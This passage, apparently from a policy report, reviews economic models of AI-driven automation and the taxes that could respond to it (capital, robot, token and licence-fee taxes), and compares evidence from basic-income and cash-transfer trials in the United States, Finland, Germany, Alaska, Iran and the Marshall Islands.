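The claim that everyone gains means that everyone is at least as well off as in an imaginary America without further automation. Compared with automation and no basic income, however, highly skilled people lose a great deal. Those born in 2050 would be 24.2% better off from automation alone, but only 4.5% better off with the basic income as well. Younger workers with few skills roughly break even. The payment also lowers GDP in 2050 by 2.3%, which is less than half of what automation adds.

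The simulation shows that the gains from automation could be large enough to compensate the people who lose from it. But Benzell and colleagues did not test retraining, or a payment only to less skilled workers, so their results don't show that a basic income is the cheapest way to do this. Either alternative might achieve the same result with lower taxes.

### Why the models disagree

| Study | Largest yearly payment, as a share of GDP | Who owns capital | Who pays | Whether skills respond to the payment | What the authors compare it with |
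|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaimovich and colleagues | 0.13% | Professionals | Professionals, from earnings | No | The same economy without the payment |
| Daruich and Fernández | 17% at first | Households that save | Workers, from earnings | Yes | The same economy without the payment |
| Atolia and colleagues | 18.2% | Entrepreneurs | Mostly entrepreneurs, from capital | No | The economy before automation |
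| Benzell and colleagues | 5.1% | Households that save | Middle- and high-skilled workers, after 20 years of debt | No | An economy without further automation |

Much of the disagreement comes from the comparisons in the last column. The two studies in which everyone gains compare having both automation and a payment with having no automation, so their results include the benefits of the machines as well as the effect of the payment. The two that find losers measure the effect of the payment alone. Measured that way, the highly skilled also lose in the model of Benzell and colleagues.

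Who owns the capital matters because a basic income can reduce saving. In Atolia and colleagues' model, entrepreneurs always own all the capital and workers never save, so a payment to workers cannot make them save less. In Daruich and Fernández's model, ordinary households save partly in case they lose their jobs. A basic income gives them less reason to save, so the capital stock shrinks and workers become less productive. Most real households fall between the two models, with some savings but much less than the rich.

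Skills explain much of the loss to later generations. In Daruich and Fernández's model, at least 42% of the loss arises because parents develop their children's skills less and give them less money when they grow up. Neither of the more favourable models allows for this. Benzell and colleagues tax the highly skilled at about 50%, which would have discouraged some people from joining that group if the model had let them choose how much to learn. The effect would probably be smaller than in Daruich and Fernández's model, because Benzell and colleagues' payment is less than a third as large relative to GDP.

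The models also differ in how strongly people respond to taxes. Jaimovich and colleagues assume that hours of work react to a temporary change in pay three times as strongly as Daruich and Fernández assume. This is one reason their tiny basic income reduces GDP by more than it pays out. If that effect grew in proportion to the payment, a basic income of 17% of GDP would reduce GDP by about 31%, compared with the 12.9% that Daruich and Fernández find. Measuring how people respond to cash payments can help researchers choose between these assumptions.

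The choice of tax matters most for the automation argument, which relies on the owners of machines to pay for a basic income. Atolia and colleagues can tax capital at 45% because entrepreneurs in their model cannot move it abroad. Benzell and colleagues find that a corporate tax would have to be nearly 100% to raise 5% of American GDP, since capital would leave and falling interest rates would shrink the remaining tax base. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that a basic income would probably need international coordination for this reason. Without such coordination, Benzell and colleagues have to tax wages, which works in their simulation because workers still receive 63% of American income in 2050.

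## Models of an economy in which machines can do most work

In the simulations of past automation, people keep much of the work, and highly skilled people usually gain. But many people who want a basic income because of AI expect machines to replace skilled labour too. No economy has near-full automation, where machines can do almost every task the economy needs, so economists can study its effects only with models.

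### What limits production

The economists Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka set out a simple framework in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. It has three inputs: physical capital such as factories, computers and robots (K), human cognitive work (H) and AI software (AI). Machines need instructions (S), which can come from people or from AI. Production has two steps:

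1. S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω). Human work and AI together provide the instructions.
2. Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ). Machines and instructions produce national output, Y.

The parameters α and β are weights. Growiec and colleagues assume that θ is negative, so better instructions achieve little without more machines to carry them out. What happens to workers depends mainly on ω, which determines how easily AI replaces people. They consider three stages:

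- **AI as a tool.** People have to direct the AI, so ω is negative. As AI becomes plentiful, human work becomes the scarce input. AI's owners gain at first, but most of their share of income eventually goes back to workers.
- **Partial automation.** AI can do some essential tasks alone, while others still need people. Workers move into the remaining tasks, which become scarce and well paid. AI's owners may gain for longer, but the long-run result is the same.
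- **Full automation.** AI can do every essential task, so ω is positive. Workers' share of income falls towards zero.

Partial automation has the same long-run result no matter how few tasks are left to people, as long as the economy cannot do without those tasks. The difference between automating most essential tasks and automating all of them is therefore larger than it may seem.

To see how the stages differ, suppose a country starts with one unit of each input, both weights are 0.5 and θ is −1. The amount of AI then grows ninefold. The value of ω is −1 if AI is a tool and 1 if it fully replaces people. Hardware, meaning all physical capital, either stays the same or grows in step with the instructions.

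| Case | National output | Workers' share of income | Workers' pay (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 25% | 100 |
| AI is a tool, same hardware | 129 | 32% | 165 |
| AI is a tool, more hardware | 180 | 45% | 324 |
| AI replaces people, same hardware | 167 | 1.7% | 11 |
| AI replaces people, more hardware | 500 | 5% | 100 |

If AI replaces people and nobody builds more hardware, workers lose almost nine-tenths of their pay. If investors build enough hardware, workers earn as much as before, while output grows fivefold and the owners of capital and AI receive the whole gain. Near-full automation therefore need not make workers poorer than they are today. How much they need a basic income depends partly on how fast companies build computers and robots.

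Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of hardware to eventually receive almost all income, because hardware becomes the scarce input. Companies can copy software onto any suitable computer, but somebody has to build each computer and robot. AI companies may earn a great deal before that happens. However, the prediction requires software to keep growing faster than hardware, and the same paper assumes that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. In that case, the formula implies that software owners would keep a constant share of income. Workers' share disappears either way, but what a government should tax depends on which owners receive the income.

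### Why training loses force

When AI can do a whole job, the person who does it earns roughly what the AI would cost. A training course can help that person do more work, but it cannot raise the price of the work, which falls as AI gets cheaper. In the case with no extra hardware, a worker who doubled their skill would earn 22 instead of 11, still far below the original 100.

Training helps workers more if companies build more hardware, but owning capital matters much more than training. Workers receive 25 of the total output of 500. Doubling every worker's skill would add about 25 to their income, while a 10% tax on the other 475 would raise almost 48, ignoring its effect on investment. Differences in skill still affect wages, but wages are such a small share of output that they hardly affect who is rich.

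This argument applies only to full automation. As long as some essential tasks need people, training for those tasks can pay very well, though it is hard to know which tasks they will be. The framework also covers only cognitive work. Growiec and colleagues note that a shortage of robots could benefit manual workers for a time, so training in plumbing might keep its value longer than training in accounting.

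### Taxing capital or sharing it

Capital is much more concentrated than labour. Growiec and colleagues cite American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of company shares. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one person has everything. So when income moves from labour to capital, inequality rises unless something offsets it.

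They favour two policies for this situation. One is a basic income that governments fund from taxes on capital and increase as capital income grows. The other is universal basic capital, which here means that everyone owns an equal share of the country's capital and receives the income from it. (The term can also mean a lump sum paid at adulthood.) One proposal they cite would require large firms to transfer some of their shares to a public fund. People would not be allowed to sell their stakes, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

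A basic income funded by a capital tax and shared ownership of capital can pay the same amount. If capital earns $60,000 per person, a 25% tax provides $15,000 each, and so does a public fund that owns a quarter of all capital. Growiec and colleagues think shared ownership would hold up better over time. Its payments grow automatically with capital income, whereas the owners of taxed capital have reasons to hide it, move it abroad and lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly. They call this prediction speculative. Shared ownership also works as insurance, because it pays most when wages make up the smallest share of income.

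They are less keen on taxes on AI software, such as a "token tax" on the units of text that AI companies charge for. It could reduce inequality at first but would raise little revenue if software became abundant and cheap. Land cannot be moved abroad to avoid tax, but natural resources earn less than 5% of income. Taxes on consumption could work well during the transition, but would fail if AI systems used a large part of output for purposes other than human consumption.

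The framework does not show how high any of these taxes could go, because it leaves out how people would change their saving and investment in response. In the equations, a tax of almost 100% on capital income makes everyone's income equal and does no damage. In practice, few people would build data centres under such a tax, and in the example a shortage of hardware makes wages collapse.

### The layoff trap

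Growiec and colleagues take the pace of automation as given. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas ask whether competing firms would automate more than is good even for their owners.

Suppose a firm pays a wage w for a job that AI could do at a cost of c. Automating the job saves s = w − c. The worker loses the wage, but a new job or benefits replace a fraction η of it. The worker would have spent a fraction λ of the remaining loss on the industry's products, so the industry's sales fall by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. If the industry has N equal firms, each loses only ℓ/N in sales.

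Firms automate the easiest jobs first, so each further job is harder to automate. If a firm has already automated a share α of its jobs, installing AI in the next one costs kα. The firm stops when automating another job would no longer raise its own profit:

s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales:

s − ℓ − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ)/k

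The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. It is zero for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss, and grows with the number of firms.

Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their wages in the industry, and 30% of lost income is replaced. For each dollar of wages that AI replaces, a firm saves 70 cents and the industry loses 35 cents of sales (0.5 × 0.7). In a market with very many firms, each firm's share of that loss is close to zero, so firms automate 0.7/k of their jobs, twice the 0.35/k that would be best for them jointly.

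If k equals the wage, these rates are 70% and 35%. At 35%, the firms together gain about 6% of their original wage bill. At 70%, they are no better off than with no automation, because lost sales and installation costs use up the whole saving. Workers lose 49% of their income at the higher rate, instead of 24.5%. Even if every firm foresees this, none can prevent it alone. A firm that holds back gives up its own savings and still loses sales when its rivals lay people off.

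| Policy, with very many firms | Jobs firms automate | Jointly best rate | Wage income lost after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 35% | 49% |
| Basic income | 70% | 35% | 49%, but everyone receives the payment |
| Replacing 60% of lost income instead of 30% | 70% | 50% | 28% |
| Tax of 35% of the wage on each automated job | 35% | 35% | 24.5% |

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, as in the earlier example of ten firms, a basic income does not change how much firms automate. A tax on profits makes no difference either, because the choice that gives a firm the most profit before the tax also gives it the most afterwards. Retraining and wage insurance narrow the gap because they replace income for the people who lose it, but only a tax on automation closes it completely. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later.

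For a job that pays $50,000 a year, the tax in the example would be $17,500, more than the $15,000 a year that the AI costs. To collect it, the government would have to know how many jobs each firm had automated. That would be difficult to work out for a new company that had used AI from the start instead of hiring people. Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that if only one country introduced the tax, firms might automate abroad instead.

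If most displaced workers found better-paid jobs, η would be greater than 1 and the result would reverse. Each layoff would then increase the industry's sales, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidise automation. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this describes most economies, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

### Are the lost sales a real loss?

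The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spend half, each 70-cent saving adds 35 cents to sales, which offsets the 35 cents the displaced worker no longer spends. But as firms automate harder jobs, installation costs reduce the saving, so owners have less to spend and sales fall. In Falk and Tsoukalas's extended model, a seven-firm industry in the example would automate 61% of its jobs instead of 65%, still well above the best joint rate of 35%.

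Falling wages do not solve the problem either. Suppose layoffs cut wages by a fifth while the cost of AI stays the same. Firms then save less by automating and choose an automation rate of 50%, while the jointly best rate at that wage is 22%. The gap between the two rates narrows from 35 percentage points to 28. It would close only if wages fell almost to the cost of AI, which would leave workers little to spend.

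A stronger objection to the result is about how the model counts losses. In the basic version, firms make the same quantity of goods however much they automate, and they sell all of it. When spending falls, the price falls too, so part of what firms lose is a gain for customers who still have an income. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that measuring in money understates how much people can buy when AI raises output.

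The model also has only one industry. Owners who spend less on its products may buy other things or invest in data centres, which creates demand in other industries. Central banks can also cut interest rates when total spending is weak. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem is probably worse in reality than in their model, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. Which effect is larger depends on whether somebody spends or invests the money that firms save.

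They suggest testing the theory by looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, which would be hard to explain without the layoff trap because cheaper technology would normally raise profits. They expect this pattern to appear first in industries with many competing firms and very capable AI. They accept that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale, and that the effect may stay too small to detect if people find new work quickly. For now, the model is a good reason to prepare an automation tax but a weak reason to impose a large one.

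### Why other economists favour a small robot tax

Other economists have reached much smaller numbers by asking whether a robot tax can help a government reduce inequality, instead of looking at lost sales.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) assume that the government can see how much people earn but not whether they do routine work that robots can take over. Suppose it gives generous support to everyone who earns $30,000. A routine worker on $15 an hour works 2,000 hours to earn that much, but an engineer on $100 an hour could earn it in 300 hours and claim the same support. A tax on robots raises routine workers' wages relative to the engineer's. This reduces the engineer's incentive to cut her hours, so the government can give more support. But the tax also makes production less efficient, which limits how high it should be.

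In the 2020 working-paper version, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next decade and 0.6% in the third, then zero. The tax helps people who chose routine work before robots spread and can no longer change occupation. Once they have retired, the government wants young people to choose other work, and protecting routine wages would give them less reason to do so. Automation raises output and total tax revenue in this model, so the government does not need a robot tax to replace the taxes that displaced workers used to pay, which is Bill Gates's argument for one.

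Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how robots replace people. Their method needs only an estimate of how much robots change wages at different points in the income distribution. Using American evidence from Acemoglu and Restrepo, they estimate that the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, as Dizikes (2022) reports in *Should we tax robots?* Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep tax are right to favour a tax but wrong about its size. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as robots spread, because each extra robot may then have less effect on inequality.

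These low rates depend on an economy that still needs plenty of human labour. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that robots raise demand for non-routine workers and that the young can join them. Costinot and Werning base their estimate on factory robots that changed wages only modestly. If AI replaced non-routine workers too, the young would have no safe occupation to choose, and the case for ending the tax would weaken. Both studies show that a government with a good income tax gains little from a robot tax today, but neither shows that the tax should stay small under near-full automation.

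### How much AI would have to earn

A robot tax of a few per cent would not fund a basic income. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) considers how capable AI would have to become for its profits to pay for a basic income of $12,000 a year for each American adult, which would cost about 11% of GDP. Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks and that 60% of the income from AI goes on running costs, such as computing power and safety work.

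If the government takes 14.5% of the rest, the effective federal tax rate on American companies, AI would have to become 5.6 times as productive as today's automation at those tasks. If the government takes a third, AI would have to become 3.2 times as productive. Nayebi concludes that better tax collection or public ownership can replace a good deal of technical progress.

However, the budget formula implies impossible amounts of AI income. For the government to pay out 11% of GDP, AI's income as a share of GDP, multiplied by the 40% left after running costs and by the government's share, must equal 11%. The table lists the required AI income as a share of GDP alongside Nayebi's results. The national examples use company tax rates as rough guides to what governments could collect.

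| Government's share | Productivity Nayebi requires | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (United Arab Emirates) | 7.7 times | 306% |
| 14.5% (United States) | 5.6 times | 190% |
| 20.6% (Sweden) | 4.4 times | 133% |
| 29.7% (Japan) | 3.5 times | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |

AI cannot earn more than the whole economy produces, so at the current American rate, AI profits alone could never fund this basic income, however much AI improves. The model does not account for this because it does not cap AI's share of income at 100%. Even if the government took a third of AI profits, AI would have to earn 83% of GDP, leaving at most 17% for wages and everything else.

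Lower running costs would make a basic income much easier to fund. If AI earned 40% of GDP, the government would need 69% of what remained after running costs at Nayebi's figure of 60% of earnings, but only 34% if those costs fell to 20%. A smaller payment would also be easier to fund. If it cost 5% of GDP, AI would need to earn 38% of GDP, assuming running costs stayed at 60% and the government took a third of the remainder. Nayebi's broader point, that AI can become extremely capable without its profits funding a basic income, therefore holds despite the faulty numbers.

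Nayebi also points out a conflict between competition and funding a basic income. If a few companies dominate AI, they make large profits that a government can tax. More competition lowers prices but leaves less profit to tax. Lower prices help everyone who buys the products, but people with no income would still need money to buy them.

Governments can also receive profits by owning assets. Singapore's government is allowed to spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on its public reserves, and Norway has invested its oil revenues in a national fund. A low tax rate therefore does not always mean that the public receives little of the profits.

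### Countries that import AI

A country that imports its AI may be unable to tax most of the profits. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, modelled this case for a country like Britain, where firms use AI owned by American or Chinese companies.

Suppose a British firm makes £100 from using AI, then pays the AI's foreign owner £80 in licence fees. The fees count as a business cost, so a 25% tax on the firm's remaining £20 profit raises only £5. A 10% tax on the fees would raise £8. In the simulation, ordinary company taxes, robot taxes and token taxes raise little from the foreign owner's profit. A robot tax applies to machines in British factories, but the lasting profit comes from the AI model and leaves the country. Only taxes at the source reach that profit, such as a tax on AI companies' local revenue or on licence fees as they cross the border.

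Token taxes have practical problems too. Wossnig describes objections by Dave Friedman, who points out that AI companies define their own tokens and could reduce the number without changing the service. The price of a token has also fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed tax per token would soon be higher than the price of the AI.

The simulation assumes that profits from foreign AI amount to about an eighth of national output. Foreign owners reinvest some of these profits and end up with about 70% of the country's capital. If their profits grow as automation spreads, they end up with almost all of it. A tax on residents' wealth cannot stop this, because the owners live elsewhere. These results depend heavily on how much AI companies can charge. If the companies have to compete on price, customers will keep more of the gains and less money will leave the country.

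Growiec and colleagues show that when income from capital and AI goes abroad, measured inequality at home can fall because fewer residents are rich. Inequality statistics could therefore hide the fact that the country is becoming poorer.

Even a tax at the source might not raise much. Wossnig tests a 30% tax on licence fees, well above the limits in most tax treaties. On payments worth an eighth of output, it would raise at most 3.75% of output, about a third of the cost of Nayebi's basic income. A country without AI companies could instead build up a public fund that buys shares in foreign ones. The country would then receive part of the profits without taxing them, but it would first have to find the money for the shares, and would lose some of it if the companies failed.

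## Cash payments: randomised trials and permanent programmes

Cash trials measure how people respond to a basic income, which simulations have to assume. They also provide most of the evidence on the third premise of the automation argument, that unconditional money helps people who lose work more than the alternatives would. Researchers usually look first at how much less recipients work, because lower earnings leave a country less to tax. They also ask whether recipients study, find better jobs or become happier.

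### What randomisation isolates

People on welfare work less than other people, but this is little evidence of what the payments do, since many people receive them because they have no work. Most benefits also shrink as earnings rise, which gives recipients a second reason to work less. Economists want to isolate the income effect, the change in how much people work caused only by having more money.

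In a randomised trial, researchers measure the effect of cash by choosing recipients at random and paying them regardless of their earnings. The recipients and the control group are therefore alike on average, and both live through the same events. In the largest recent American trial, the payments reduced work by about an hour a week. Recipients went from working about 22 hours a week before the payments to 29 during them, but the control group went from 22 to 30 as the job market recovered from the pandemic. Without a control group, the payments would have seemed to increase work.

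Randomisation cannot show what happens when everyone receives the money. A thousand recipients spread over 19 counties are too few to change local wages, prices or customs.

### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the trial. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports its effects on work. The 3,000 participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household incomes averaged about $29,900. From November 2020 to October 2023, a random third of them received $1,000 a month and the rest $50.

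| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| In work | 63% | −4.1 percentage points |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 |
| Hours per week, participant and partner together | 40.7 | −2.5 |
| Average spell without work | 7.8 months | +0.8 months |
| Has an idea for a business | 58% | +4 points |
| Has ever started or helped start a business | 30% | No clear change |

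Recipients of the larger payment got $11,400 a year more than the control group. Their own income from other sources was about $1,800 a year lower, or 16 cents for each extra dollar. Partners also worked less, and the household's total income from other sources fell by about $3,200, or 28 cents per dollar. These are the economists' preferred estimates, which combine several measures. The size of the effect is uncertain because state payroll records alone show a 6.6-percentage-point fall in employment, while surveys show a fall of only 2.3 points. Payroll records miss some freelance and temporary work, but the surveys showed no sign that recipients had moved into it.

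Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or looking for jobs. They took longer to find jobs, but the jobs were no better, although advocates of a basic income often argue that extra money lets people wait for better work. Vivalt and colleagues asked about 35 aspects of job quality, including pay, stability and treatment at work, and could rule out even a small overall improvement. Average hourly pay was 13 cents lower, and a rise of more than 58 cents was very unlikely.

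Recipients felt better in the first year, but by the second year the difference was no longer statistically significant, and by the end it had disappeared. Stress, mental health and food security followed the same pattern. A one-year trial would have missed this decline. The money still had value to recipients, since they continued to spend more than the control group and chose to use part of it to buy free time.

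The reduction in work adds little to the cost of paying poor people. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the government lost about 4 cents in tax for each dollar of payments, because recipients' tax rates were low. A universal payment would also go to people who earn more and pay more tax. In the trial, participants who started above the poverty line seemed to cut their earnings more than those below it, though this comparison is less certain than the main results.

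In Jaimovich and colleagues' model, GDP falls by about $1.80 for each dollar of basic income. The trial suggests that recipients' response to the money would account for only a small part of such a loss. The rest would have to come from the effects of taxing professionals, which the trial did not test.

Several smaller American trials found no effect on employment, but that may be because they paid less. One of them, Baby's First Years, gave low-income mothers $333 a month and a control group $20. If the mothers had cut their earnings by 16 cents per extra dollar, they would have earned only about $600 a year less, which a trial can easily miss.

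### Did recipients retrain?

Recipients mostly did not use the money to train for better jobs, so there is little sign that a basic income could partly replace a retraining programme. About 15% of the control group enrolled in college or another post-secondary programme, and the larger payment raised this by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. It had no significant effect on degrees or informal courses. About 3% of the control group planned to take job training, and the share was about one point higher among recipients. That rise is not reliable evidence either, because the economists tested so many outcomes that a few were bound to look significant by chance.

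Recipients spent $44 a month more on what the study calls human capital, which includes healthcare, childcare and other spending on children as well as education. People in their twenties seemed to study a little more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Economists who forecast the results had expected larger gains in education and pay.

Individual stories can give a different impression. Marketplace describes a mother in the partly Google-funded Bay Area pilots who attended community college while supporting her son, mother and sister. The payments may well have made her studies possible. But 15% of the OpenResearch control group also enrolled in education, so in a pilot without a control group, many enrolments attributed to the cash would have happened anyway.

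The result shows that money alone rarely leads poor adults to retrain, so a government that wants retraining will probably have to organise it. It is not evidence that displaced workers would refuse to retrain, because few participants can have lost a career to automation, and nobody offered them a course or told them which skills employers wanted.

### Finland and Germany

Finland tested the effect of removing conditions from unemployment benefits rather than increasing them. In January 2017 it began paying 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, as Prochazka (2026) recounts in *How basic income became impossible to ignore*. They did not have to look for work, and they kept the payment if they found a job. The government chose them at random from people on unemployment benefits nationwide, and participation was compulsory, so the sample was not limited to enthusiasts.

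The payment replaced a benefit of about the same size, so people who stayed unemployed were little richer, but those who took a job kept more money. Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen found in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022) that the share of pay people lost to taxes and reduced benefits when they took a full-time job fell by 23 percentage points. Employment did not change significantly in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but the government had by then tightened the rules for other unemployed people, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

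Recipients did not stop looking for work when the government stopped requiring it, and letting them keep the payment after they found work did not get many more of them into jobs. Because the recipients were already unemployed, the trial could not show whether people with jobs would quit. *The impact of reducing welfare obstacles on union formation and dissolution* (Hiilamo et al., 2026) compared 1,999 participants with about 173,000 other unemployed people and found no effect on how often couples formed or separated.

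A German pilot that reported in 2025 was closer to the American one. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years, and the research institute DIW Berlin compared them with a control group. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had modest but not very low incomes. Recipients continued to work about 40 hours a week on average, like the control group. They were more satisfied with their lives and more likely to change jobs or take up further education.

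The German pilot is the best evidence that unconditional money can help people to retrain, but it was small. If weekly hours have a standard deviation of about ten, a comparison based on 122 recipients has a margin of error of about two hours, so the German result is consistent with the fall of 1.3 hours in the United States. Most of the German participants had steady work and no family to support, whereas 42% of the Americans had no job when the trial began and more than half lived with children.

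### The experiments of the 1970s

Before these trials, most of the evidence came from five experiments in the United States and Canada between 1968 and the early 1980s. They tested a negative income tax, in which payments shrank as families earned more. Reviewers long believed that the experiments had reduced work only slightly, and that most of the effects could be due to chance.

*What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025) overturns much of that view. Dolan (2026), in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments*, reports that the *Journal of Public Economics* has since published the study. The original analysts of the New Jersey experiment had left out about half the families, including couples who separated. In Winnipeg, the government had closed the experiment without paying anyone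 to analyse it, and many of the answers existed only on paper. The Riddells digitised these records and increased the number of couples they could study by 65%, to 821.

The Riddells also checked whether the groups were alike before the payments began, and in Seattle they were not. The whole control group joined in December 1970, but half the families in the payment group joined between August and October 1971, after Boeing's near-collapse had pushed local unemployment to a peak of 14%. Even before they were paid anything, the men in those families were earning much less than the men in the control group. A similar problem arose in Gary, Indiana, when its steel industry shrank. The Riddells therefore relied on the other three experiments. The table shows the results from those three for two-parent families.

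| Experiment | Women's hours | Share of women in work | Men's hours | Share of men in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | −21% (101 hours a year) | −22% | −10% (173 hours a year) | −6% |
| Winnipeg | −26% (144 hours a year) | −17% | −8% (123 hours a year) | −5% |
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −36% (86 hours a year) | −32% | No clear change | No clear change |

The percentage falls for women look large partly because few married women had jobs at the time. In New Jersey, a 36% fall came to less than two hours a week. Men in Denver cut their work by more than three hours a week, more than twice the effect in the OpenResearch trial.

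The effects were larger partly because these families kept less of each extra dollar they earned, as people would under a basic income funded by income tax. In this respect the old experiments are a better guide to a full basic income than a trial that gives out money without taxing anyone to fund it. But they are half a century old, and married women's decisions about work have since become much less sensitive to pay and to other income.

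Riddell and Riddell (2024), in *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, found that single mothers, by contrast, worked more in Denver and Manitoba. These women were already eligible for traditional welfare, and supporters of the negative income tax had designed it to give stronger incentives to work than welfare did. Whether a payment reduces work therefore depends on what it replaces, which fits Van Parijs and Vanderborght's argument about means-tested benefits.

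The new analysis finds an effect on separation rates only in Seattle, where the groups were not comparable, although the experiments are also remembered for breaking up marriages. Members of Congress had heard that payments raised separation rates in both Seattle and Denver, which helped turn them against the policy. In Winnipeg, couples who received the offer were more satisfied with their marriages two years later, by 12 percentage points among women and 7 among men. The share of women satisfied with their husbands' help around the house rose from 57% to 73%. Both sexes were also somewhat happier.

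These gains seem to conflict with the American OpenResearch trial, where improvements in well-being had faded by the second year. That trial was larger and measured well-being repeatedly, so it deserves more weight on whether cash makes people happier in the long run. However, its surveys did not include the same questions about marriage and housework, and cash may have lasting benefits there even if people get used to the money.

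Cash payments usually increase work in poorer countries. A meta-analysis of 72 programmes, which Knight (2026) summarises in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, found that they raised labour supply, income and spending. Many people in these countries work for themselves and cannot borrow, so cash can buy the livestock or tools that make their work productive. An American warehouse worker cannot raise their wages by buying equipment, so these results are a weak guide to how employees in rich countries would respond.

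### Payments to whole populations

If everyone in a place receives money, their spending there can create work. Suppose a town receives $10 million a year from outside. If households respond as in the OpenResearch trial, they earn $2.8 million less and have $7.2 million more to spend. If 40% of that spending becomes pay for local workers, it adds about $2.9 million to earnings, roughly offsetting the initial fall. But if the town raises the $10 million by taxing its own residents, taxpayers have less to spend, and most of the extra demand disappears.

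Alaska has paid an annual dividend from its oil fund to nearly all residents, including children, since 1982. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had resembled Alaska's before the payments. They found that the dividend had no effect on the share of people in work but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think people's spending increased demand for workers, which offset their wish to work less. Consistent with this, an earlier version of the paper found signs that employment fell in industries that sell outside Alaska but not in those that depend on local customers.

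Alaska's dividend is good evidence that a small permanent payment does not cause large numbers of people to stop working. The dividend was $1,606 in 2019, or about $134 a month, and came from oil wealth rather than a tax on wages. If a payment were seven times as large and workers had to fund it themselves, recipients' extra spending might not create enough jobs to offset the reduction in work.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has shared casino profits among its members since 1996. In *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes*, Randall Akee and colleagues (2010) compared Cherokee families with their neighbours before and after the payments of about $4,000 a year per adult began. Parents did not work less. By age 21, children from the poorest households had completed about one more year of school. The casino also created jobs, which may have helped keep parents in work.

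The Cherokee payments are the closest real test of the claim, central to Daruich and Fernández's simulation, that parents invest less in children who can expect a basic income. Cherokee children knew that they would receive payments as adults, yet they stayed in school longer. However, no tax reduced the rewards of skilled work, and the tribe encouraged young people to finish high school by releasing their savings earlier if they did.

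Iran is the only one of these cases in which people largely paid for the transfers themselves. In December 2010 the government cut subsidies for energy and bread and began paying households cash worth more than a quarter of the median income per person. The resulting higher prices worked much like a tax on consumption. In *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2018), Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no evidence that people worked less, and some evidence that women and self-employed men worked more. Nearly every household received the money, so it is hard to find a good comparison group. Inflation also soon reduced the payment's value, so the study does not show how people would respond to one that kept up with prices.

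The newest programme is in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country whose population fell from about 53,000 in 2011 to 42,000 in 2021, largely because people moved abroad. In November 2025 the country began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter. RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* reports that the money comes from a trust fund set up under an agreement with the United States, not from local taxes.

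The programme shows how a fixed budget can reduce payments in a universal scheme as more people enrol. The trust fund provides $6.6 million a quarter, according to the Marianas Business Journal. Island Times reports in *The Marshall Islands experiment with a universal basic income* that about 33,000 people had enrolled by September 2025, which works out at $200 each. Once more than 40,000 people were on the list, the same budget paid only about $160 each. Johnson reports in *Enra bump up* that the World Bank then supplied enough to restore the original amount, but had promised money for only two quarters.

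Even at $800 a year, the programme is expensive for such a small economy. Island Times cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that it will cost about 8.1% of GDP. Shops and restaurants have been crowded after each payment, but the country imports much of what its people buy, so a good part of the money goes abroad without creating local work. It is too early to know whether the payments have changed employment or persuaded anyone to stay.

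### What work gives besides income

Henning Meyer objected to a basic income on the grounds that work gives people self-esteem and structure as well as money. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, tested this in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where people had few chances to work. They randomly divided 745 refugees into three groups. One received paid work, another received the same weekly amount in cash without work, and the third was a control group. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did. Of the workers, 66% were willing to continue for a while without pay when offered the chance.

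The experiment separates the effects of work from those of income more cleanly than any study of unemployment can, because both groups received the same money. But a job may matter more in a camp, where people have little else to do, than in a city with clubs, courses and volunteering. The work was also new and temporary, so the study does not show that people would feel the same about years of warehouse work.

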